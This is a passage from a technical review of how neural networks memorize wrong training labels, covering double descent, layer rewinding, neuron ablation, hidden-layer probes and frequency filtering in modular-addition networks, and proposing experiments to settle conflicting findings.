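At each stage, they trained a linear probe on the representation, with strong weight decay to discourage memorization. If the probe does better than the network, the representation contains usable information that the readout wastes. They also measured gradient alignment, which compares the similarity of representations with the agreement of labels. For two classes, and apart from subtracting averages, it is

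$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} Y_{ij}}{\lVert K \rVert \, \lVert Y \rVert},$$

where $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the representations of images i and j, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if the images have the same label and −1 otherwise. The bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. A high value means that a new readout, trained on these representations, would at first make fast progress towards those labels. The researchers could therefore compare the pull of the true labels with that of the wrong ones.

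With label noise, the probe was more accurate than the network on both training and test images when scored against the true classes. While the network's test accuracy fell, the probe's accuracy leveled off, alignment decreased, and the classes became harder to separate in random low-dimensional projections of the representation. As test accuracy recovered, alignment with the wrong labels on the training set overtook alignment with the true ones. Without label noise, test accuracy did not dip and these patterns disappeared.

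Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation deteriorates first and that the wrong labels then dominate the updates to the readout. The deterioration plausibly helps explain why test accuracy falls. The later dominance of wrong labels does not explain why accuracy recovers, because giving them more influence should make predictions on new images worse. The measurements are better evidence of what accompanies the second descent than of what causes it.

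### Predictions that separate the explanations

Label noise strengthens the effect under all the accounts, so this can't decide between them. Underparameterized models are a better test. If the EMC stays well below the number of training examples, longer training should lower test error under the hypothesis, but in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression model, test error falls, rises, and then falls again. The formal hypothesis covers only training procedures based on neural networks, so this result contradicts the general idea but not the hypothesis as worded.

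Another difficulty comes from Nakkiran and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-100 without added noise, where test error peaked as they widened the network but not as they trained it for longer. If width and training time both acted through the EMC, we would expect similar curves. The hypothesis allows this difference only because it makes no firm prediction inside the critical zone. It also has trouble explaining Kubo and colleagues' two smaller networks, which fitted the training set but still had no second descent after a million epochs. A defender could reply that the networks' EMC was not yet far enough above 50,000.

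The experiments on layer speed favor Heckel and Yilmaz's account, which predicted that changing step sizes would remove the effect. EMC remains a useful rough guide to where the peak occurs, but their account better explains the second fall in test error. Its mathematics covers simple models, though, and the experiments on deep networks don't establish which features are learned slowly.

Probes could help distinguish between two explanations of the recovery. If the earlier layers learn slowly and cause the recovery, probe accuracy on new images should rise during the second descent. If the representation has stopped improving and only the readout changes, probe accuracy should stay flat while the network's accuracy rises toward it. Chou and colleagues have the measurements for this comparison, but they describe the recovery mainly in terms of gradient alignment.

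A more direct experiment would change the step sizes of individual layers while keeping the timing of memorization the same. Researchers would tune two runs, only one of them with matched layer speeds, so that M reached 50% and 90% at the same epochs in both, then compare their test curves. If the peak vanished only in the matched run, the layer speeds would be responsible. If it persisted in both, the earlier step-size experiments probably removed it by changing when, or how completely, the network memorized the wrong labels.

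## Layers and neurons that hold memorized labels

If a network has memorized that one truck is an "automobile", its weights must contain that information. To find it, researchers alter part of a trained network, such as one layer or a few neurons, and check which predictions change. Their results conflict. In some image classifiers, undoing the training of one late layer reverses most of the damage from wrong labels. In others, no single layer seems to matter much, and in several language models the early layers matter most.

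### Late layers in image classifiers

Stephenson and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and AlexNet on CIFAR-100 for up to 1,000 epochs. In their main runs, they gave half of the training images random labels and used no regularization, so that the networks would memorize.

They first measured the geometry of each layer. The activations that a layer produces for 50 images of one class form a cloud of points. The layer's capacity is

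$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N},$$

where N is the number of activation dimensions and P is the largest number of clouds that a flat boundary can usually separate when each cloud goes to one of two sides at random. A flat boundary in N dimensions can separate about 2N unrelated points. If the 50 images in each cloud had nothing in common, the capacity would therefore be 2/50 = 0.04. A higher value means that the layer has drawn the images of a group together.

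Stephenson and colleagues then grouped the randomly labeled images by their given labels. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the capacity for these groups was near 0.04 in every layer of VGG-16, so no layer had begun to sort images by their random labels. By the end of training, capacity had risen sharply, but only in the last few layers. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the images by true class. In ResNet-18, capacity rose in the last two layers examined, and in AlexNet it rose less strongly in the last three. But in a five-layer fully connected network on artificial data, capacity rose from just after the second layer.

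If memorization happens in the late layers, undoing their late training should reverse it. Layer rewinding tests this in three steps:

1. Save the network's weights at many epochs during training.
2. After the last epoch, replace the weights of one layer, and of that layer only, with those saved at an earlier epoch.
3. Measure the network's accuracy without any further training.

When Stephenson and colleagues rewound only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and left the three fully connected layers after it at their final weights, the network reached more than 90% of the best early-stopped network's test accuracy. In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer recovered a significant part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, the last two layers had this effect, and the final one worked best when reset to its untrained weights.

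Gradient measurements conflict with the common explanation that early layers are protected from noise because they receive smaller gradients. Stephenson and colleagues found that gradients in the early layers of VGG-16 did not become small until well after memorization. In a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the first layer had much larger gradients than the later ones. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) still cites smaller gradients in early layers as the reason to expect later layers to overfit more.

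The rewinding result has two limits. Stephenson and colleagues judged it mainly by test accuracy, not by M, and test accuracy could recover while the network still predicted the wrong labels for the mislabeled training images. Rewinding an early layer also disrupts the network more than rewinding a late one, because the early layers' weights took longer to settle and the later layers had adapted to those final weights. An early layer could therefore contribute to memorization even if rewinding it shows no benefit.

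### Sensitivity to noise during training

*Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* describes a related test on a ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 with uniform, pair-flip and instance-dependent noise. The researchers trained the whole network on noisy labels for a chosen number of epochs and froze it up to layer 9 or layer 17. They then reset the remaining layers, trained them on correct labels and measured test accuracy. For the final layer, they reported the accuracy of the network trained on noisy labels.

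Accuracy peaked earlier for the later layers and then fell further, under all three kinds of noise. The researchers concluded that wrong labels affect later layers more. However, the comparison favors the early layers, because testing them leaves more of the network to be retrained with correct labels. Freezing the network up to layer 9 leaves half of it to retrain, freezing it up to layer 17 leaves one layer, and the final-layer test leaves none. The accuracy curves would probably spread apart in this way even if noise had damaged every layer equally.

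The researchers also used their finding to improve training. They stopped training the early part of the network after 25 epochs, then reset and retrained the last block for 7 epochs and the final layer for 5, still on noisy labels. Compared with ordinary early stopping, this raised test accuracy by between 1.8 points (45% pair-flip noise) and 5.1 points (50% uniform noise). The gain fits the view that late layers need less training on noisy data. But the later stages also used a different optimizer with a much smaller learning rate, which may explain some of the gain.

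### Layer tests that single out no layer

Maini, Mozer and colleagues challenged the late-layer account in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They trained ResNet-9, ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In most runs, they trained for 50 epochs with 10% of the labels wrong.

The first experiment compared the gradients from clean and corrupted examples in each layer. The 10% of examples with corrupted labels produced about as large a total gradient as the 90% with clean labels, and no layer stood out. While the network was memorizing, the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions, and their cosine similarity was below −0.75 in every layer for most of that time.

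This is weaker evidence than it seems about where the network stores wrong labels. The two groups' opposing pulls must be about equal in size in any layer where they nearly cancel, whether that layer stores many wrong labels or none.

Their rewinding test is more informative because they measured M. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on M, even when the replacement weights dated from when the network had memorized fewer than 20% of the wrong labels. In ResNet-50, the block that mattered most was the third on CIFAR-10 and the fourth on MNIST. The layers that mattered for M also tended to matter for clean examples, so a fall in M after rewinding a layer may show only that the network needs that layer for clean and mislabeled examples alike.

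Maini and colleagues therefore added a retraining test:

1. Reset one layer of the trained network to its initial weights and freeze all the others.
2. Train the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on clean examples only.
3. Measure M on the corrupted examples, which this layer has not seen since the reset.

For most layers of ResNet-9, including the last few, M returned to nearly 100%. The reset layer could not have relearned the wrong labels, so the other layers must have contained enough information to produce them. For example, earlier layers might already give the mislabeled truck the features of an automobile. A later layer that has learned from clean examples what automobiles look like will then classify it as one.

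The test can show that a layer is redundant, but it can't show that a layer holds the memorized labels. If M stays low, the layer may have held the labels, or retraining may have found a different solution that fits the clean examples equally well. On MNIST, M rose above 70% while layer 5 was retraining, then ended below 10%. Maini and colleagues treat such a temporary rise as proof that a layer is redundant. This is reasonable, because the rise shows that the layer can work with weights learned without access to the wrong labels.

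They repeated the tests on unusual images with correct labels. After they retrained any one layer on only typical images, the network again classified all the unusual ones correctly. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) likewise reports that the neurons most important for minority-group examples lie in several early layers as well as the last few.

### Switching off neurons until a prediction flips

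The next step was to look for individual neurons. In convolutional layers, Maini and colleagues treated a whole channel, meaning the output of one filter across the image, as a neuron. For each example they proceeded as follows:

1. Calculate which neuron's removal should most increase the loss on this example while keeping the average loss on other training examples low.
2. Set that neuron's output to zero.
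3. Check the prediction, averaged over five copies of the image with random noise added. If it has not changed, return to step 1.

The noisy copies make it harder for the search to succeed through tiny changes that flip a prediction without revealing anything about memory.

In a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, researchers had to remove an average of 5.1 neurons to flip the prediction for a mislabeled example and 15.7 for a clean one. More than 90% of the memorized examples required removing fewer than ten. The neurons were spread over several layers in much the same way for both groups. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 percentage points higher after removing the neurons behind a memorized label than after removing those behind a clean example's prediction.

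The number of neurons partly measures how fragile the prediction is, so the low count does not prove that about five neurons *store* a wrong label. Everything the network has learned about trucks pushes a mislabeled truck back towards "truck", so a small disturbance may be enough to change the prediction. A correctly labeled truck has many features supporting its label, and the search must remove more of them. Using the count to find wrong labels works well, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.93 for second-split forgetting time.

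Maini and colleagues also tested whether they could choose where a network memorizes. In their "example-tied dropout", a fixed share of the neurons in each layer is always active. Each training example is also assigned its own small set of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the network trains on that example. After training, the researchers switch off all the example-specific neurons. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the chance level of M if the network treated corrupted images like test images.

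| Dataset | M before | M after | Clean accuracy after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after | Chance level of M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 | 3.1 | 90.8 | 79.3 | 82.7 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 99.6 | 1.4 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 1.2 |

Switching off these neurons brought M almost down to chance. Most of the clean images the network then misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset. *FairDropout* (2025) applies the same method to minority groups in data with misleading correlations. The method shows that a training procedure can make a network keep its memorized labels in separate neurons, but not that ordinary training does so.

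### Fine-tuned language models

Dankers and Titov (2024), in *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, applied these tests to text. They fine-tuned four pre-trained 12-layer language models (BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 12 classification tasks, with 15% of the labels wrong.

Unusually, they first checked whether the methods could find memorization in a known place. They trained networks in which a task with wrong labels could change only two layers, at the bottom, in the middle or at the top. Retraining layers on clean examples almost always identified the right ones, as did layer swapping, which replaces layers with those of a network trained on the correct labels from the same starting point. Two other methods, one based on gradients and one on probes that tell clean from corrupted examples, ranked a correct layer first only slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with one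 time in six for guessing. This is a further reason not to rely on gradient comparisons, though this test particularly suits swapping and retraining because they also change whole layers.

In networks where all layers had learned the task, swapping any single layer usually removed fewer than 15% of the memorized labels. For two tasks that Dankers and Titov examined closely in OPT, they had to swap 7 to 10 of the 12 layers to remove nearly all of these labels. The average error on clean examples after swapping was only 0.3%, so general damage to the network did not explain the loss of memorized labels.

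Early layers mattered more than late ones overall, which is the reverse of what Stephenson and colleagues found. To compare tasks, Dankers and Titov calculated a center of gravity,

$$\text{center} = \sum_{i=1}^{12} a_i\, i,$$

where $a_i$ is the share of the total effect that belongs to layer i. If all the layers mattered equally, the center would be 6.5. Most values lay near the middle but leaned towards the early layers. The lean was strongest for language-understanding tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For topic classification, deeper layers played a larger part. The four models ranked the tasks similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 in the retraining test. In a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered more than the late ones.

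Dankers and Titov also followed the activations of corrupted examples from layer to layer. On average, the activations moved gradually from the center of the true class towards the center of the assigned class. The better a model generalized on a task, the later the layer at which they crossed the midpoint, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across all models and tasks. This may be because a network that easily recognizes the true class does so in its early layers, which leaves more for later layers to override than on a hard task.

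This pattern could reconcile the text results with memorization in the late layers of image classifiers, but it doesn't explain why the image studies disagree. Maini and colleagues' networks reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST, where the pattern predicts memorization in late layers, yet the final layers were redundant.

### Splitting the neurons of arithmetic networks

If some neurons hold the general rule and others hold the exceptions, removing the second group should leave a network that makes no errors. Liu and Lu tried this on modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer, so the question of depth doesn't arise. Each hidden neuron m has input weights $u_m$ and $v_m$ for the two numbers and output weights $w_m$. They scored it by its strength,

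$$\text{strength}_m = \lVert w_m \rVert_\infty\ \phi\!\left(\lVert u_m \rVert_\infty + \lVert v_m \rVert_\infty\right),$$

where the bars denote the largest absolute weight and φ is the activation function. The score estimates the most that a neuron can contribute to any answer. An alternative score measured how regularly the output weights repeat, since networks solve modular addition with periodic weights.

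Liu and Lu ranked the neurons by strength. They formed a "generalization" group by adding neurons one by one, strongest first, until accuracy on a correctly labeled validation set peaked. They then built a second group, starting with the weakest neuron, until it could reproduce the wrong labels to a set level of accuracy. In wide enough networks, the two groups did not overlap.

Keeping only the generalization group improved accuracy on new pairs modestly, with the clearest gains when few labels were wrong. Filtering the weights of all the neurons by frequency improved it far more. When Liu and Lu applied the same filter to the generalization group alone, accuracy was lower than with all the neurons, so the discarded neurons must have held part of the rule. The rule and the memorized labels were spread over the same neurons. The comparison is stronger because Liu and Lu had used correct labels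 to choose the group.

Du and colleagues found that a single neuron can contribute to both correct addition and memorization in their transformer trained on ordinary addition. They compared the final network with a checkpoint from before memorization, when it still answered the mislabeled sums correctly. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. Its activation for 3536 + 4028, which equals 7564 but was labeled 6108, dropped from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. Its response to most other sums stayed much the same.

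To test whether such changes cause the wrong answers, they ran the final network on a sum but replaced one layer's neuron activations with those from the earlier checkpoint for the same sum. This sharply reduced memorization and left performance on new sums almost intact. As a control, they inserted activations from an unrelated mislabeled sum. Even these did little harm in the lower layers, which suggests that the higher layers matter more in this network.

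The memorized wrong answers depended on more than one path through the network. When Du and colleagues disabled the attention heads that read the first digits of the two numbers, the network gave far fewer correct answers, while its recall of memorized ones fell less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits reduced recall of the memorized answers about as much but barely affected the correct ones. The network apparently used several digits at once to recognize a mislabeled sum, so losing some of them only partly impaired its recall.

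### Directions in the weights

Neurons may be the wrong units to look for. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divided weights into directions, each of which can involve many neurons. They sorted the directions by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move along a direction. A direction that helps fit one wrong label affects the loss on one image, so its average curvature over thousands of images is low. A direction that is used for a feature shared by many images has high average curvature.

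They trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on ImageNet for 300 epochs, giving 10% of the images random labels. In the last layer, clean images activated the top tenth of the directions more than twice as strongly as memorized ones did. This pattern did not appear when they sorted the directions by their size in the weight matrix, without using curvature. Stronger weight decay generally made the separation between clean and memorized images clearer.

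These measurements show which directions respond to memorized images, but they don't show whether the wrong predictions depend on those directions. To test for dependence, Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature directions from language models. This suppressed the recitation of memorized text but also impaired arithmetic and the recall of facts, so these directions do more than store isolated examples.

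### Why the studies disagree

Measuring geometry shows where memorization becomes visible, rewinding shows where a change undoes it, and switching off neurons shows what a prediction depends on. These three methods can identify different places in the same network. Suppose a truck image mislabeled "automobile" starts at position 0, the center of the trucks, and each of ten layers moves it 0.1 towards position 1, the center of the automobiles. The network predicts "automobile" if the image ends up beyond 0.5.

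Every layer contributes equally, but the truck crosses the midpoint in layer 6, so a geometric measure would place memorization in the second half of the network. Rewinding any one layer leaves the truck at 0.9, and the prediction stays wrong. Rewinding five layers brings it back to the border. If one neuron in each layer moves the truck, switching off any five of these neurons has the same effect, and a search would find a handful of neurons scattered over the network. If each layer instead pushes the truck in proportion to how far it has already moved, early layers matter most, as in the text experiments, because stopping the first movement stops all the rest.

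This example does not explain the VGG-16 result, because rewinding a single layer could not have restored most of the lost accuracy if all layers had contributed equally. Either the last convolutional layer contributed much more than its share, or test accuracy recovered while M stayed high. The studies also trained their networks differently. Stephenson and colleagues gave half of the images random labels and trained for up to 1,000 epochs at a small learning rate. Maini and colleagues corrupted the labels of a tenth of the images and trained for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that peaked a thousand times higher. A network that has to store 25,000 arbitrary labels may use its layers differently from one that has to store 5,000.

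Switching off the neurons that are active for one input may not remove a memorized example from a network. *Finding DoRI* (2025) demonstrates this weakness of ablation in diffusion models that generate images from text. Very different inputs could make such a model reproduce the same memorized image, through very different patterns of activation in every type of layer tested. In a classifier, the five neurons whose removal flips a prediction for one photograph may not be the five that matter for a cropped or mirrored copy of it.

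### An experiment that could decide between them

A decisive study would apply all the methods to the same trained networks. Researchers would train VGG-16 and ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with either 10% or 50% of the labels wrong, then measure clean accuracy, chance-corrected M, R and test accuracy after each intervention. If rewinding the last convolutional layer raised test accuracy and R but sharply lowered M, that layer would be essential to memorization in that network. If test accuracy rose while M stayed high, the two image studies would not contradict each other.

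They should also transplant layers in the opposite direction, from a network that has memorized wrong labels into one trained from the same starting weights on correct labels. Rewinding a layer can show only that memorization depends on it. If transplanting the late layers alone raised M, those layers would be sufficient to produce the wrong labels. They should also test each method on networks in which only chosen layers can learn the wrong labels, like those of Dankers and Titov, to see whether it finds memorization where it is known to be.

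In the text experiments, changing one layer removed fewer than 15% of the memorized labels, which Dankers and Titov take as a sign that many layers jointly store each label. But if each label were stored in just one of the 12 layers, with different labels in different layers, changing one layer would also remove only about 8% of them on average. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to record, for each mislabeled example, which single-layer changes make the network predict the true class.

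## Internal features that keep the true class

A network can predict "automobile" for a mislabeled truck while its hidden layers still encode that the image shows a truck. This is almost guaranteed near the input, because the pixels show a truck regardless of the label. After training on wrong labels, deeper layers may not keep features from which a simple probe can recover the true class. Li and colleagues found such features in their comparison of architectures, but they fitted their linear model on correct labels, so the linear model may have learned part of the task itself.

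### A classifier built from hidden activations

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by giving their probe only the labels on which the network had trained, wrong ones included. Their "minimum angle subspace classifier" examines one layer at a time:

1. Pass every training image through the trained network and record the layer's activations.
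2. Group the activations by given label, and add the negative of each one so that every group is centered on zero.
3. Find the principal components of each group and keep enough of them to account for 99% of its variance. They span a flat subspace through the origin, one for each class.
4. Record a new image's activations and predict the class whose subspace makes the smallest angle with them.

They trained eight combinations of network and dataset without dropout or similar techniques, until the network fitted at least 99% of the given labels or reached 500 epochs. They drew replacement labels from all classes, so some replacements were correct by chance. The table gives the test accuracy (%) of the network's own output and of the subspace classifier on its best layer, for each share of labels replaced. For comparison, they also built the subspaces from the true labels.

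| Network and dataset | Prediction from | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | Network output | 87.4 | 73.3 | 54.2 | 32.1 |
| | Subspaces, given labels | 96.9 | 96.5 | 94.8 | 83.4 |
| | Subspaces, true labels | 97.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | Network output | 77.7 | 61.4 | 43.3 | 25.6 |
| | Subspaces, given labels | 83.6 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 73.9 |
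| | Subspaces, true labels | 84.3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 79.9 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Network output | 67.4 | 51.5 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| | Subspaces, given labels | 67.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 43.9 |
| | Subspaces, true labels | 69.4 | 68.1 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | Network output | 28.4 | 20.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| | Subspaces, given labels | 38.0 | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| | Subspaces, true labels | 39.5 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 15.0 |

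With the given labels, the classifier beat the network in every combination except ResNet-18 at 20%. The later layers did well in the MLP at 80%, the flattened output of the convolutional part did best in the Fashion-MNIST network, and layers near the input did best in ResNet-18. Ketha and Ramaswamy picked the best layer by its test accuracy, which someone with only noisy labels could not do. With so few layers to choose from, this probably inflates the figures only slightly.

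They say they don't know why the method works so well. Averaging is probably part of the reason. When 80% of the MNIST labels are replaced, the images labeled "4" consist of about 28% real 4s and 8% of every other digit. A network with millions of weights can learn to tell these images apart one by one, but a probe that summarizes thousands of them by their common directions responds mainly to the surplus of real 4s. Other probes they tried, such as nearest neighbors and the distance to each class average, were about as accurate.

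### The same probe on untrained networks

Averaging also works on the features of untrained networks. Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the classifier to networks with random starting weights, whose own predictions are no better than guessing. The classifier, built from the given labels, still beat the output of the *trained* networks, except when 20% or fewer of the labels had been replaced. A probe that outperforms a network that has memorized its labels is therefore weak evidence that training produced good features, and the untrained network is a fairer baseline.

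Trained networks usually beat that baseline in at least one layer. One of the exceptions was the MLP on MNIST at 80%, where the classifier had raised accuracy from 32.1% to 83.4%. This was the most striking gain in the table, but it did not come from training, since the same classifier did even better on random weights. With subspaces built from true labels, every trained network beat its untrained version in at least one layer.

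### New images and memorized images

All these accuracies concern new images. A network's hidden features could serve well for new trucks even if the activations of the mislabeled truck itself had moved over to the automobiles. To see what happens to memorized images, one needs the share of mislabeled *training* images that the probe assigns to their true class, which is R measured at a hidden layer instead of the output. Ketha and Ramaswamy report this share, in percent, for the classifier built from the given labels:

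| Network and dataset | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 93.7 | 91.3 | 87.6 | 72.1 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 81.4 | 79.2 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| MLP, MNIST | 77.6 | 38.7 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The convolutional network on MNIST is the clearest case. With 40% of the labels replaced, it fitted 98.6% of the given labels, so M was at least 0.96. The probe found the true class for 91% of the mislabeled images. So for at least 87% of them, the network output the wrong label while the true class could still be read from a hidden layer.

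In AlexNet, by contrast, the probe at 20% label noise raised test accuracy by almost ten points but recovered the true class of only 0.2% of the mislabeled images. At 40%, the probe on one layer gave the true class for about 60% of all training images, which Ketha and Ramaswamy count as a success. But 60.4% of the labels were correct, so a probe that repeated every given label would have scored the same.

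A low figure in this table doesn't prove that the activations have lost the true class, because the probe can memorize too. Each mislabeled image was used to build the subspace of its wrong class. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so a subspace with enough dimensions can pass close to all the images used to build it. This happened in another experiment, where they trained AlexNet on correct CIFAR-100 labels, then replaced 80% of the labels and built the subspaces from the altered set. The probe matched nearly all the labels in the altered set, about five times as many as the network did, although the network had never been trained on the replacements.

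High accuracy from subspaces built with true labels is equally hard to interpret. At 20% label corruption, such a probe gave the true class for 99.8% of AlexNet's mislabeled training images but only 39.5% of test images, so it had mostly stored the true labels it was built with. Building the subspaces from half of the training set and testing them on the mislabeled images in the other half would prevent stored labels from raising or lowering the accuracy.

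### Hidden accuracy during training

A follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026), applied the classifier at checkpoints throughout training, starting before the first update. In most networks, the classifier's test accuracy rose with the network's own until the network's accuracy peaked. The network's accuracy then fell steeply, while the classifier's accuracy on the best layers fell less and leveled off.

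In ResNet-18, by contrast, the probe's accuracy on the first layers, which have 16,384 activations, was already high before training and changed little afterwards. At high replacement rates, this initial accuracy exceeded the trained network's early peak. Much of this network's hidden accuracy therefore comes from the probe and the random starting weights.

The follow-up also examined how complicated a probe has to be. If $p_{c,1}, \dots, p_{c,K}$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace of class c, the original classifier predicts, for activations z,

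$$\arg\max_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} (z \cdot p_{c,k})^2.$$

The squares make it a quadratic classifier, so it might read information that a network's linear output layer could never use. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore built a linear version with a single vector $v_c$ for each class. It is the first principal component of the images with that label, with its sign chosen so that their average projection is positive. The prediction is

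$$\arg\max_c\ z \cdot v_c.$$

This linear probe often did better than the quadratic one, particularly when many labels were wrong, but it did much worse in the first layers of ResNet-18. They compared the best layers of trained and untrained networks in 28 cases, which covered seven combinations of network and dataset at replacement rates from 20% to 80%. Training improved the linear probe's accuracy in 27 cases and the quadratic probe's in 24.

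Logistic regression is also linear, but it chooses its weights by minimizing the loss on the given labels. In most networks, its accuracy in at least one or two layers fell along with the network's own. A probe fitted to wrong labels in the usual way can therefore reproduce the network's decline instead of showing whether the features still distinguish the true classes.

The linear probe can be used to repair a network. The last layer computes the score of class c as $w_c \cdot z + b_c$. Setting each $w_c$ to $v_c$ and each $b_c$ to zero makes the network's predictions identical to the probe's, without further training or any correct labels. In most networks, this edit raised test accuracy at every epoch in the later part of training. It did not help ResNet-18, where probes on the late layers were no more accurate than the network's output, and it lowered that network's accuracy at low replacement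 rates.

In several networks, the edit also lowered accuracy on the given training labels to about the share of those labels that were correct (64% when 40% had been replaced). This would be expected if the memorized answers had disappeared. The last hidden layer therefore contained usable information about the classes, and the memorized answers depended on the specific output weights learned in training.

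The repair did not always last. Ketha and Ramaswamy edited networks at epoch 40 and then trained them on the same labels for another 60 epochs, with one run per setting. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional networks kept most of the gain unless many labels were wrong. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network soon performed about as it would have without the edit, and an MLP with 80% of labels replaced ended up worse than if it had not been edited.

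### Frequency filtering in modular addition

Liu and Lu could go further, because mathematicians know what a good solution to modular addition looks like. If the hidden units square their input, a network can solve the task exactly with weights that rise and fall as cosines:

$$u_a = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113} + \varphi_a\right), \quad v_b = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113} + \varphi_b\right), \quad w_k = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega k}{113} + \varphi_c\right).$$

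Here $u_a$ and $v_b$ are one neuron's input weights for the numbers a and b, $w_k$ is its output weight for answer k, and ω is the neuron's frequency. Write α and β for the two angles inside the input cosines. Squaring their sum produces the term

$$2\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \cos(\alpha + \beta) + \cos(\alpha - \beta),$$

and α + β depends only on a + b. If $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$, the output weight is in step with this term at k = a + b, and also when the two differ by 113, which takes care of the remainder. Neurons with different frequencies all agree only at the correct answer, and the unwanted terms can cancel between neurons with different phases.

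Liu and Lu's main networks used ReLU, for which nobody has found an exact solution, but their weights were also partly periodic. The researchers guessed that each neuron's strongest frequency carried the rule and that the rest served memorization. After training, they filtered the network as follows:

1. Split each neuron's output weights into frequencies with a Fourier transform.
2. Find the frequency with the largest magnitude.
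3. Keep only this frequency in the neuron's output weights and in both sets of input weights.
4. Run the network with the filtered weights, and separately with what the filter removed.

Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network answered new pairs almost perfectly. The removed part could still fit many wrong labels but contributed little on new pairs. In the filtered weights, the phases approximately obeyed $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$, though less closely when more labels were wrong. Liu and Lu also replaced ReLU in the trained network with squaring. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the network reproduced fewer wrong labels.

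They tried a simpler filter on a transformer, keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the weights that produce its answer.

| | Clean training examples | M | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 100% | 100% | 76.8% |
| After filtering | 98.1% | 36.8% | 87.8% |

The filter removed most of the memorized answers and almost none of the correct ones. Liu and Lu do not report R, so it is unclear how often the transformer gave the true answer instead.

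The filter supplies only part of the solution. Its designer must already know that the rule is periodic, and filtering also improved networks trained on correct labels, so it does more than remove memorized errors. But in an untrained network, a neuron's three phases would be unrelated, and keeping one frequency in each set of weights would not make the network add. The relation between the phases has to come from training. The result is therefore better evidence of a hidden rule than most probe accuracies, although few tasks have a solution that anyone could write down in advance.

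### Where the prediction for a mislabeled image settles

Nearest neighbors can show how a network's representation of a photograph changes from layer to layer. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) found the 30 training images whose activations in each layer were most similar to a given image's, and took their most common label. They define the image's prediction depth as the earliest layer where this label matches the network's final prediction and keeps matching it in all later layers.

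Typical images can settle at the input, while those that settled only at the final output were mislabeled or visually confusing. This is consistent with the network grouping a mislabeled truck with other trucks until the late layers, and only then with automobiles. Prediction depth alone doesn't establish this, because it measures where the vote reaches the final answer, not which class won before that. A correctly labeled but unusual truck can settle just as late.

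On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomized, Baldock and colleagues found that the accuracy of these votes changed across the layers of a trained VGG-16 in a similar way to the network's accuracy across training epochs. They also found that images whose predictions settle in early layers tend to be those a network learns early in training.

The true class is hardest to recover from the last hidden layer. Late in training on correct labels, the features of each class tend to converge to a single point, a pattern called neural collapse. If the features of all images labeled "automobile" collapsed completely, no probe could distinguish the mislabeled trucks from real automobiles. Nguyen, Levie and Lienen (2022) report in *Memorization-Dilation* that memorizing wrong labels spreads these clusters out. A probe could therefore still recover the true class, though the spread need not follow the true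 classes.

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, compared layers without using labels. For each image, they found its nearest neighbor in representation A and looked up that neighbor's rank by distance in representation B. With N images, their measure is

$$\Delta(A \to B) \approx \frac{2}{N} \times \text{average rank in } B.$$

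This measure is near 0 if neighbors in A are also neighbors in B, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. By this measure, the last hidden layer of very wide networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 was nearly the same whether or not a moderate share of the training labels was wrong. Information was lost between that layer and the class scores. This agrees with Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that some networks could be repaired by changing only the output weights. But Umar and colleagues think that the hidden features of such wide networks come to resemble random ones, so they may be insensitive to wrong labels partly because they depend little on any labels.

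### Features learned from random labels

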